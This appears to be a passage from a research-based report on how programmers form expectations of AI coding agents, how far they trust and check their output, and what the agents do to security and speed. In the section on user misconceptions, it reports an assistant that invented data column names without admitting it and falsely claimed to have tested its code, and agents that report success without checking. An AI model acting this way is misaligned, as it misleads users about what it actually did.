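Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, all on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code. They followed the agent's decisions and tested the program instead, and two of them refused to let the agent install extra software packages. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked.

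Developers read less of the code when they know less about it. This is understandable, because unfamiliar code takes longer to read and they catch fewer mistakes in it. Running the program instead is a sensible way to find visible faults, but it works badly for flaws that only someone who knows the subject would think to look for.

Of the nine developers who reviewed everything, five had the agent make the corrections and four made them by hand. One developer preferred to ask the agent because this kept the whole history in the conversation. Another edited the code directly to avoid explaining everything again later. Under SWE-chat's definition, sessions by the five who asked the agent could count as vibe coding, even though they had read every change. The title's claim that professionals "don't vibe" is therefore compatible with SWE-chat's finding that agents write virtually all the code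 in 41% of sessions.

The 99 survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time. Five said agents were suitable for producing finished code without changes or verification, and 23 said they weren't. Nobody said an agent could replace human decisions. By contrast, in the survey by Santos and colleagues, 26% of professionals said they would be comfortable using generated code in production without human validation, and another 21% said they would be comfortable doing so for non-critical tasks. That question measured comfort rather than actual use, and some respondents had less than a year's experience.

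The observed developers also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. Most came through the researchers' own contacts, and Huang, Reyna and colleagues sought survey respondents who were interested in AI tools. The study shows that experienced developers can work with agents and still review every change, but it does not measure how many do so in their everyday work.

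Programmers can miss flaws even when they review code carefully. One of the developers who reviewed every change said agents had helped him finish a migration in three days instead of about two weeks, and that he didn't think anyone had caught a bug since. The defects that Patel and colleagues studied had also passed human review.

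## How expectations change with experience

Before asking an agent for a date filter, a programmer has some idea of whether it will succeed. That guess is the p in the stopping rule, and it affects which tasks people delegate, how much detail they give and how often they retry. Beginners have to guess before they have seen the tool do anything similar.

### Where first expectations come from

Many first expectations of AI come from working with people. A colleague who can build an orders page can almost certainly correct a spelling mistake on it, but an AI model may fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) used maths tasks on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how difficult people find them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty when predicting its results, and could hold on to mistaken beliefs even after many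 observations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities at different tasks to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

Programmers can also give too much weight to a single striking result. The blog Chuniversiteit describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions to make a chatbot behave like a professional chef. They struggled largely because they generalised from one success or failure and treated the chatbot like a person. Under the uniform prior used earlier, one success on a new kind of task should raise the expected success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, and one failure should lower it to 1/3, so neither is enough to conclude that the tool can or can't do such tasks.

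Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how far people revise their expectations. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, earning $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

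Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid the chance of success times 50 cents. On that assumption, the bids imply expected success rates of about 54%, 48% and 42% after the tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Expectations rose with the tool's success rate, but by much less. Some bids may have been low because participants were cautious with money, or because they had to write their own prompts and doubted themselves more than the tool. Failures on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones, which is surprising if people judge AI by human standards of difficulty.

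First expectations can also be too low. In *The Programmer's Assistant* (2023), participants rated their expected experience with a chat assistant 3.0 out of 4 on average, and their actual experience 3.6. About three-quarters rated the experience higher than they had predicted.

### Wrong ideas about what the assistant can reach

Users may also believe that an assistant has opened a web page or run a program when it can do neither. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such beliefs in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The version of ChatGPT in WildChat could only read and write text, with no web access, no way to run code and no memory of earlier conversations, so any request that assumed these abilities was mistaken.

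The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations containing Python code. They then read the 754 candidates left after cleaning and found at least one of eight misconceptions in 450, or about 4% of all the conversations screened. This is a minimum because the screening will have missed some, though some users may have been testing the assistant without believing it could do what they asked.

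Four misconceptions account for most of the cases:

| What the user assumed the assistant could do | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Users who assumed it again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a web page or other online source | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Calculate like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Run code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Produce images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

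The other four expectations were that the assistant would remember earlier sessions, act on the user's computer, know the latest version of a code library, and clear the conversation on command. Each appeared in five to eight conversations.

The assistant often did not make clear that it could not do what the user asked. One user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset at a web address. The assistant could not open the link, so it guessed the column names. When the program crashed, it told the user to check that the columns existed, but did not admit that it had made them up. In another conversation, it claimed to have tested its code against a website. Sometimes it added a warning to its answer, or gave the user a script to run instead of the result. A word search found explicit refusals in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations, although this method misses indirect refusals.

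A text-only assistant can write a plausible answer about a web page it hasn't read more easily than it can fake a picture. This may be why no user who asked for non-text output did so again in a second conversation, while 18% of those who expected web access expected it again. O'Brien and colleagues point out that users who met a clear refusal may instead have given up on the assistant, leaving no further conversations to count. They also excluded users who seemed content with a Python script instead of a picture, which raises the refusal rate for images.

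Many current agents can browse the web and run code, so these assumptions are now often correct. But products that look alike may differ in what they can do, and an agent that can run tests may still report success without checking, as in some of the breakdowns described earlier.

### Liking Copilot without working faster

A tool can exceed a programmer's expectations without improving the results. In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) gave 24 people, 23 of them students, two Python tasks each, with a limit of 20 minutes per task. Participants did one task with Copilot and the other with Intellisense, an ordinary completion tool that suggests one word or symbol at a time. The researchers randomised the order of tasks and tools. The tasks ranged from deleting two columns of a data file to drawing a formatted chart.

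Participants failed five of the 24 tasks they attempted with Copilot and two of the 24 with Intellisense. Reported times averaged 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with Intellisense. Neither difference was statistically significant. The averages leave out failed tasks. If each failure counts as the full 20 minutes, both averages are between 11 and 12 minutes and Copilot's apparent speed advantage disappears.

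Of the 24 participants, 19 preferred Copilot to Intellisense and 23 found it more helpful. They liked having a starting point, even a faulty one, and not having to search the web. Only ten felt more confident about Copilot's code than about Intellisense's suggestions, so at least nine preferred Copilot without having more confidence in its code. Their preference therefore can't be explained simply by overestimating the quality of that code.

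In three of the five failures with Copilot, participants saw that the code was wrong but underestimated how long it would take to fix. One of them spent the whole 20 minutes on a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) meant to find the links in a web page. A program that reads the page's structure would have been a better approach, but the participant stuck with Copilot's suggestion.

Half of the participants said Copilot's code was hard to understand and change. The more experienced programmers in *Grounded Copilot* (2022) did not seem to have this difficulty. A later study, *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), found that students adding to existing software took 34.9% less time on their first task with Copilot. The tasks were different and the tool was newer, so both results can be right.

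### What programmers do differently

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of programmers' habits. It analyses 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in which 899 developers used Cursor or GitHub Copilot inside a code editor. The sessions date from September 2024 to March 2026, and most belong to small personal projects. They were collected from SpecStory, as were many of those in the study of breakdowns. A language model labelled the purpose of each message. The study did not follow individual developers as they learned, so it shows which habits are common but not how people acquired them.

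After a disappointment, programmers may keep using the assistant only for easier work. Eight of Vaithilingam's participants said they trusted Copilot only with simple tasks. Others don't use an assistant at all. When Akhoroz and Yildirim surveyed 143 students on a game development course for *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (2025), 22% reported never using language models for coding. Some distrusted the answers, while others wanted to learn by solving problems themselves or didn't need help. Among people who keep using agents, the trend is towards harder work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates what freelancers would charge for the work done in each session with the company's Claude Code agent. By this rough measure, the average session's value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.

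Programmers can keep delegating a hard task by splitting it into parts. Three of the people who finished the hardest task in Vaithilingam's study with Copilot wrote a separate prompt for each part, as did the more successful developers in *Sharp Tools*.

Programmers can also specify more of what they want, but they do much of this after seeing a result. In Tang and colleagues' editor sessions, only 5.9% of messages asked for something new. Requests to change existing code made up 24.8%, and 7.2% redirected the assistant when its code ran but didn't do what the developer intended. The researchers call this "progressive specification". Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones, and a third of all messages, such as "Nope, still gray", had 50 characters or fewer.

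Such a short message can be sensible because it takes a few seconds to write and may save the developer from diagnosing the fault. If it fails, adding information will probably help more than rewording it. *Substance Beats Style* (2024) examined prompts by 80 beginning students and found that they failed because of missing information rather than phrasing. The students used a model from before 2023, but a better model would still lack any requirement that nobody had stated.

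Developers who keep giving the same correction can turn it into a standing rule. In about 6% of the messages in the editor sessions, developers set limits on how the assistant should behave, for example by telling it to analyse the code without changing it, or to stop and ask when it met an error. In another 6.9%, they asked for documents, often plans or progress notes that the assistant would read later. Assistants don't always follow these rules, and one developer asked why the assistant was not following a file of saved preferences.

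Notes of this kind also make it easier to start again in a new session. Within a session, a message reporting a failed fix was 5.2 times as likely as usual to follow another such message. Between the last message of one session and the first of the next, the figure fell to 1.2, though developers tended to continue the same kind of work. Tang and colleagues conclude that people start new sessions to clear the conversation rather than to change tasks. Part of the drop is to be expected, because "still broken" means little to an assistant that has not seen the earlier attempts.

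There is less evidence about switching tools after a failure. *Learning curves*, an earlier report by Anthropic (2026), provides the closest evidence. Paying users of the company's chat product chose Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. This suggests that some users match the model to the task, but it doesn't show whether they switched because another model had failed.

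Finally, programmers can lower their standard for a usable result. Vaithilingam's participants valued wrong code that pointed them in the right direction. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 people at a technology company for *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*. Of the respondents, 88% felt more productive with an assistant, though many kept only 25–50% of the code it generated.

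Simon's theory predicts that people's standards will rise as good results become easier to get. In SWE-chat, users pushed back at a steady rate during 2026 while agents improved. Rising standards could explain this, but so could people taking on harder tasks. Researchers have rarely asked about expectations directly. Vukovic and colleagues reviewed 35 earlier surveys and found only one that included such questions.

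### Whether experience improves results

Programmers could adopt all these habits and still get no better results. Anthropic's two reports have the largest samples on this question, but the company was studying its own products and used its own model, Claude, to judge whether users had succeeded. The company also benefits if people believe that practice with its tools improves results.

The report on expertise covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task, from novice to expert. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can be rated an expert without knowing any Python. "Verified success" required a favourable judgment and hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if there was clear evidence of a problem,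 such as an error or a dissatisfied user.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandonment after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software job. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. Anthropic counted a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Novices failed more often, and nearly half of their failures after trouble were abandonments, compared with roughly a quarter to a third for the more expert groups. Some of the abandoned sessions may never have needed any code.

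The link between expertise and success comes partly from how expertise was rated. Claude rated users as more expert if they gave precise directions and corrected Claude more than it corrected them. When a session goes badly, perhaps because the task is unusual, the user may look less expert. The ratings also measure knowledge of the task rather than practice with the agent, so a user rated as an expert in accounting could be using Claude Code for the first time.

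*Learning curves* comes closer to measuring practice by comparing people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, in a sample from February 2026. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow kinds of task, and about 4 after further adjustments for the model, country and type of use. The longer-term users were also more likely to refine work over several messages and less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. The sample covers all kinds of use of Claude's chat product, and only about a third of the conversations involved computing or mathematics.

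As Anthropic acknowledges, early users may have been more skilled from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed 80% of the time and half succeed 60% of the time, for an average of 70%. If half of the less successful group leaves within six months, the average among those who remain is 73.3%, even though nobody has learned anything. Following the same people over time, including those who quit, would help separate learning from departures. Researchers would also have to account for new models, because a better model can improve a user's results.

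The evidence that experienced users work differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that experience makes them more successful. Users probably do learn to get better results, since supplying missing facts and dividing up tasks both seem to help, but how much they improve is unknown.

### Low expectations that go out of date

Programmers who expect too much of an agent will delegate the task and may see it fail, which gives them a reason to expect less. Those who expect too little do the work themselves and learn nothing about the agent, even if a new model could now do the job. This argument is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

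Suppose an agent failed at three 20-minute database jobs last spring. Starting from the uniform prior, the programmer now puts the chance of success on the next such job at 1 in 5. With 5-minute prompts, delegating saves time only if that chance is above 1 in 4, so the programmer does these jobs by hand. If the latest agent succeeds 60% of the time, delegating would take 13 minutes on average, and the programmer loses an average of 7 minutes per job without noticing.

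Trying the agent again saves time overall, on average, if more than three similar jobs will follow. The retry itself loses about a minute, because the prompt takes 5 minutes and the programmer, who puts the chance of success at 1 in 5, expects it to save only 4. But a success would raise that estimate to 1 in 3, and delegating would then save a net 1.7 minutes or so on each later job. This calculation treats the old failures as fully relevant. They are weaker evidence about a new model, so the case for a retry is stronger when the model has changed. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warns that even consistent failure by one model is far from sufficient evidence that no other model can do the task.

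Expectations can go out of date quickly. If the length of tasks agents can handle doubles every 3.6 months, an agent from six months ago could handle tasks only about a third as long as today's agents can. Programmers may hear about the improvement from colleagues or discover it while delegating something else. They could also keep a few requests that failed and run them again whenever a new model comes out.

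High expectations can persist too. Someone who never spots the missing orders from 31 March may delegate the next filter with more confidence.

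## Trust and how closely programmers check

Trusting an assistant means being willing to rely on its output, for example by committing a date filter without reading the code. People can like a tool, use it heavily or expect it to do well without trusting it in this sense. Most participants in Vaithilingam's study preferred Copilot to ordinary completion, but fewer than half had more confidence in its code. A developer can use an agent all day and still read every line it writes. They may also expect an agent to succeed 95% of the time but refuse to rely on it for code that charges customers' cards, because a single error there would do too much harm.

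### Too much trust and too little

The usual account of trust comes from *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See's review of research on how people work with automated systems. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much accept output they should have checked (over-reliance), while people who trust it too little redo or reject work that was good enough (under-reliance).

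The rule for when a check is worthwhile can show whether a programmer relies on the agent too much or too little. In the earlier example, the 10-minute check is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above about 12%. The programmer who skipped it, thinking the chance was 10% when it was 20%, relied on the agent too much. A programmer who thinks the chance is 20% when it is 5% relies on the agent too little, and spends 10 minutes on a check that saves 4.2 minutes on average.

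Trust can also be right on average but wrong for each task. Suppose half of an agent's changes have a 5% chance of a flaw and the other half 35%, for an average of 20%. A programmer who checks every change gains an average of 6.8 minutes per change, after subtracting checking time. One who can tell the two kinds apart and checks only the riskier half gains 9.7 minutes. Lee and See call this ability to distinguish levels of reliability "resolution".

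Programmers may judge reliability by features that have little to do with it. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, showed 173 programmers AI-generated solutions to a JavaScript problem, some with explanatory comments and some without. They measured adoption by comparing each person's final code with the AI's. The comments affected how much of the code people adopted, whatever their level of expertise. Relying on comments can be reasonable, because they can make code easier to check. But faulty code can have equally clear comments, so a programmer who relies on them will also trust faulty code.

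Seeing an error can also reduce trust more than it should. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. According to the summary of research in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people lose confidence in an AI system faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistakes, but being able to modify the AI's advice can overcome the aversion. Programmers who can edit an assistant's code have that ability, but many users of browser-based builders do not.

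Researchers could test for algorithm aversion among programmers by showing two groups the same faulty filter and telling one group that a colleague had written it. The bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues made no such comparison, but bids fell only slightly after more failures, which suggests that people can also be slow to lose trust.

### What developers say

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asks about trust in its yearly survey. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), published in October, 14,304 people said when they trust the output of AI tools or agents:

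| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not for important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or they don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The most popular answer is ambiguous. It could come from a developer who hardly relies on the assistant and reads every line before committing, or from one who relies on it a good deal and runs the program once because the result is easy to see.

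Stack Overflow compares surveys that asked different questions when it reports what it calls a huge increase in trust, from 31% one year to 87% the next. The 87% combines the four answers that express any trust. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked how much people trusted the accuracy of AI output. Of 33,244 respondents, 3.1% trusted it highly and 29.6% somewhat, while 26.1% distrusted it somewhat and 19.6% highly. The remaining 21.6% presumably chose a neutral answer.

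A developer who thinks AI output is often wrong, but uses it for small jobs, might well have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 the same developer, with the same opinion, could choose "low-risk tasks only" and count towards the 87%. If only people who trust AI for many tasks counted in 2026, the trend would reverse and trust would appear to have fallen from 32.7% to 22.9%, though that comparison is no more valid than the official one.

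The 31% is doubtful too, because the published 2025 answers add up to 33%. Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) gives 31% as the share who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2024, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

The respondents may also differ. Our World in Data points out that they choose to take part, so they are not a random sample of developers. Fewer than half of those who took the 2026 survey answered the trust question, compared with about two-thirds in 2025.

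The earlier drop in trust is easier to believe. VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax* (2025) reports that the share who trusted AI's accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), a neutral option added in 2025 shifted some of the answers. But a neutral option should reduce both trust and distrust, whereas the share who distrusted AI rose from 31% to 46%.

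For 2026, the closest question is about whether respondents view AI tools favourably, not whether they trust them. The share with a favourable view was 59.7% in 2025 and 62.0% in 2026, on similar scales. Even though the two questions differ, it would be odd for trust to nearly triple while this share hardly changed.

According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. This fits the idea that people rely on AI more where they can check its work and less where mistakes could do more damage.

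The 2025 survey also asked about frustrations. Of 31,476 respondents, 66% had encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Press reports sometimes give 45% instead of 66% for the first complaint, possibly because a company blog post, Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), did so. The respondents included 23.5% who said they didn't use AI tools regularly. Among the rest, the share who had encountered "almost right" solutions must have been between 56% and 86%, depending on how many of the 23.5% also chose that answer.

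Programmers who say they distrust AI also do not necessarily catch its mistakes. Vukovic and colleagues cite a study by Klemmer and others in which developers mistrusted the security of AI output but rarely found problems in it. The developers may have been too suspicious, may not have looked closely enough, or may have looked and missed the flaws.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

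Usage logs show how much people let an agent do before they check. By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can approve everything automatically. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

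These trends can be compatible, even though one suggests more trust and the other less. Suppose the agent is about to delete the wrong file. A user who approves each action can refuse this one without interrupting the agent, while a user who has turned on automatic approval has to stop the agent as it works. Both are supervising the agent, but only the second adds to the interruption rate.

This change in method could explain the whole increase only if users interrupted far more often under automatic approval than under manual approval. Assuming the same number of turns in each kind of session, they would have to interrupt about 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% under manual approval. Other causes probably contribute. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks and have a better sense of when to step in.

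Some of the pattern may come from people changing a default setting they find annoying, rather than from growing trust. Some may also come from people who never came to trust the agent leaving early, as may be the case in Anthropic's comparison of newer and longer-term users.

More interruptions don't prove that people catch more mistakes. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7%. Researchers can't tell from the logs how many errors passed without an interruption.

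Anthropic's staff did come to rely on Claude Code more as it became more reliable. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

In products that outside customers build on Claude, people were less involved in harder work. They were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If complex work is more likely to contain flaws, then under the checking rule it should usually get more scrutiny. But approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical, and a careful review at the end may find more flaws than hundreds of hasty approvals.

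### What developers inspect

Interviews give a better idea of what this supervision involves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The results therefore describe committed users at well-resourced companies, using the agents available that summer.

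Developers did much of their supervising before the agent wrote any code. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and kept files of standing instructions. They also drafted plans with the agent and divided the work into small pieces they could test separately.

The programmers rarely watched the agent work. Their tasks were small and finished quickly, so most waited for the result. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that an agent seldom recovered when redirected halfway through, and so would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. An interruption in a log may therefore come from someone who was barely watching.

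Most of the discussion was about reviewing the finished work. Developers read the changed lines, ran tests, tried the program by hand and sometimes asked another language model to judge the result. One developer read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code behaved. Another, who only needed a demo, was happy to let the agent "run wild". A third reviewed an agent's changes to existing software more strictly than a person's. This could be algorithm aversion, or calibrated trust if agents do worse than people in that code.

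Reviewing is slow partly because the developer didn't write the code. One developer who wanted to change a font size spent quite some time working out how the program set it. Corrections add to the reviewing, because an agent that fixes one fault may also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

To save time, they used four shortcuts. The study did not measure how often these fail, but each rests on an assumption, and the date filter that loses the orders from 31 March shows how a flaw could get past it:

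| Shortcut | Assumption | How the flaw gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Review the plan instead of the code | The agent followed its plan | The plan includes the last day, but the code leaves it out |
| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests cover the right cases | Every test order is from the middle of the month |
| Skim the code and the agent's summary | Serious mistakes stand out | The comparison looks perfectly ordinary |
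| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent knows better than the developer | The developer doesn't know that the library treats a date as midnight |

One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. They would then have to read the tests carefully instead, and someone would still have to think of edge cases such as the last day of the month.

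The fourth shortcut is the hardest to avoid, because people use it when they lack the knowledge to check. One developer released a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They read every line and thought the code "looked legit". In the checking rule's terms, such a review may take a long time (a high v) and still have little chance of finding a flaw (a low d). Another developer gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because different models tend to fail in the same places.

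Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can follow. Like other ways of settling for a good-enough result, the shortcuts are harder to justify in code that handles passwords or payments than in a prototype.

### Confidence in insecure code

Insecure code usually works, so running it gives a programmer no reason to doubt it. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, ran the best-known experiment on this problem. They randomly gave 33 people access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, while 14 worked without one. Most were students. Everyone could search the web and attempted the same security-related tasks, five of which entered the analysis:

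| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restrict access to one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, yet on average they rated their solutions as more secure on every task. The assistant gave one participant message-signing code that would not run because a line was missing. The participant added the line, wrote tests to check whether the code worked, saw them pass and submitted an insecure solution. The participant had not thought to doubt anything except whether the code worked.

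The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. The group without an assistant was so small that each person accounts for 7 percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, student status and security training, the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

Among people with the assistant, those who wrote secure code trusted it less. On the folder task, they rated its ability to write secure code 1.5 on average, while those whose solutions were insecure rated it 4.0. But only four people with the assistant solved that task securely. The reason for the difference is also unclear. Trust may have led people to check less, or people who knew little about security may have both trusted the assistant more and written less secure code.

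Newer experiments have not settled the matter. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which people repair security flaws and hidden tests check whether the repairs work. The researchers expect language models to produce more "fake fixes", which pass the visible functional tests but leave the software open to attack. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, the only two fake fixes came from people working without a model, but the sample is far too small to mean much.

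In the closest recent test, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks each, one with GitHub Copilot running OpenAI's GPT-4o and one without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection. The other used OAuth, which lets a program read someone's Gmail account without their password. The developers knew the researchers would assess security.

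Copilot helped the developers produce working code. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of 22 succeeded with it, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But none of the solutions to either task was fully secure, and Copilot had no significant effect on security. It therefore doubled the number of insecure OAuth programs that worked, and working programs are more likely to reach users.

Overconfidence was common both with and without Copilot. Developers recognised that their solution was insecure in only 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. An assistant may therefore add little to the confidence many programmers already have. Nobody wrote fully secure code even without help, which left limited room for Copilot to make the results worse.

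Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert, but its first answer accepted any server's certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. When the developer asked it to check again, it fixed the problem. The other asked for a security review, received useful advice and finished the task without acting on it.

Mousavi and colleagues then added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption settings, but only 42% of the cases in which the program did not check that it was connected to the right server. On the OAuth task, it did not mention three protections that every solution lacked. A developer who assumed the review was complete would have had more reason to trust a program that was still insecure.

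## Effects on individual speed

An AI coding assistant makes a programmer faster only if it saves more time than the programmer spends checking, correcting or discarding its code. Researchers have to measure both amounts of time, because programmers' own impressions of their speed have proved unreliable.

### The time account for one task

Suppose that the date filter would take 60 minutes to write by hand. With an assistant, the programmer spends time on prompts, waiting, reading and repair, and perhaps on some manual work as well. The saving is 60 minutes minus the total. The job might go in any of three ways (the minutes are illustrative):

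| | Good first result | Late abandonment | Hasty acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Waiting | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Reading and testing | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| Repairing the result | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing the filter by hand | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Total on the day | 25 | 103 | 8 |
| Repairing a missed flaw later | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Full total | 25 | 103 | 98 |

In the second column, the programmer sends four prompts that take 12 minutes each and then writes the filter alone. They learn enough from the failures to shorten the manual work by 5 minutes, but they still lose 43 minutes, more than the 35 that a good result saves. If every task ended in either a good result or late abandonment, the programmer would lose time overall once more than about 45% of tasks were abandoned late. If they stopped after one failed prompt, they would lose at most 12 minutes on each failed task, and about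 three-quarters of tasks could fail before they lost time overall.

Accepting a result without checking it looks fastest when time is measured only up to the commit. By that measure it saves 52 minutes, but repairing a serious flaw later turns the saving into a loss of 38 minutes. Not every unchecked result has such a flaw. If one in five did, later repairs would average 18 minutes per result and the total time would average 26 minutes, about the same as for a carefully checked result.

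Programmers who supervise several agents can review one agent's work while another is running, so waiting is not always lost time. This overlap makes it hard to tell how long each task took.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to measure the net effect on speed, a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use it. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they used AI, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old.

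Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Estimate or measurement | Effect of allowing AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
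| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured figure adjusts for how long developers thought each task would take without AI. The unadjusted difference was 34%, partly because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder. Developers reported their own times, but faulty reporting probably doesn't explain the result. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% using the recorded times and 24% using the reported times.

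The setting was difficult for AI because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict contribution standards, and the developers already knew them well. There was moderate evidence that AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task. Earlier experiments that Becker and colleagues cite found that AI made people 21% and 56% faster, but on tasks the researchers had set. The 56% came from writing a very basic web server, which resembles many examples in a model's training data. A programmer starting a small project in an unfamiliar language might well have saved time in 2025 with the tools that slowed these maintainers down.

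### What slowed the developers down

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code generations in Cursor. In recordings of 44 tasks on which AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it.

If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, these shares come to about 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Those 16 minutes can't fully explain the slowdown, because they are less than the 19 minutes added and must also offset any time the AI saved on coding and searching. Developers also spent time writing prompts, and they had somewhat more time with no activity on the screen.

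The acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of lost time, since a developer can reject a bad suggestion in seconds or work on it for an hour. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then reverted all the changes and wrote the code alone. For a task that takes 105 minutes by hand, a 19% slowdown is 20 minutes, so losing an hour to prompting, waiting and reviewing in one of every three tasks would be enough to produce it. Time in the recordings was sorted by activity, so the 9% for review doesn't separate out time spent on attempts that the developer later abandoned.

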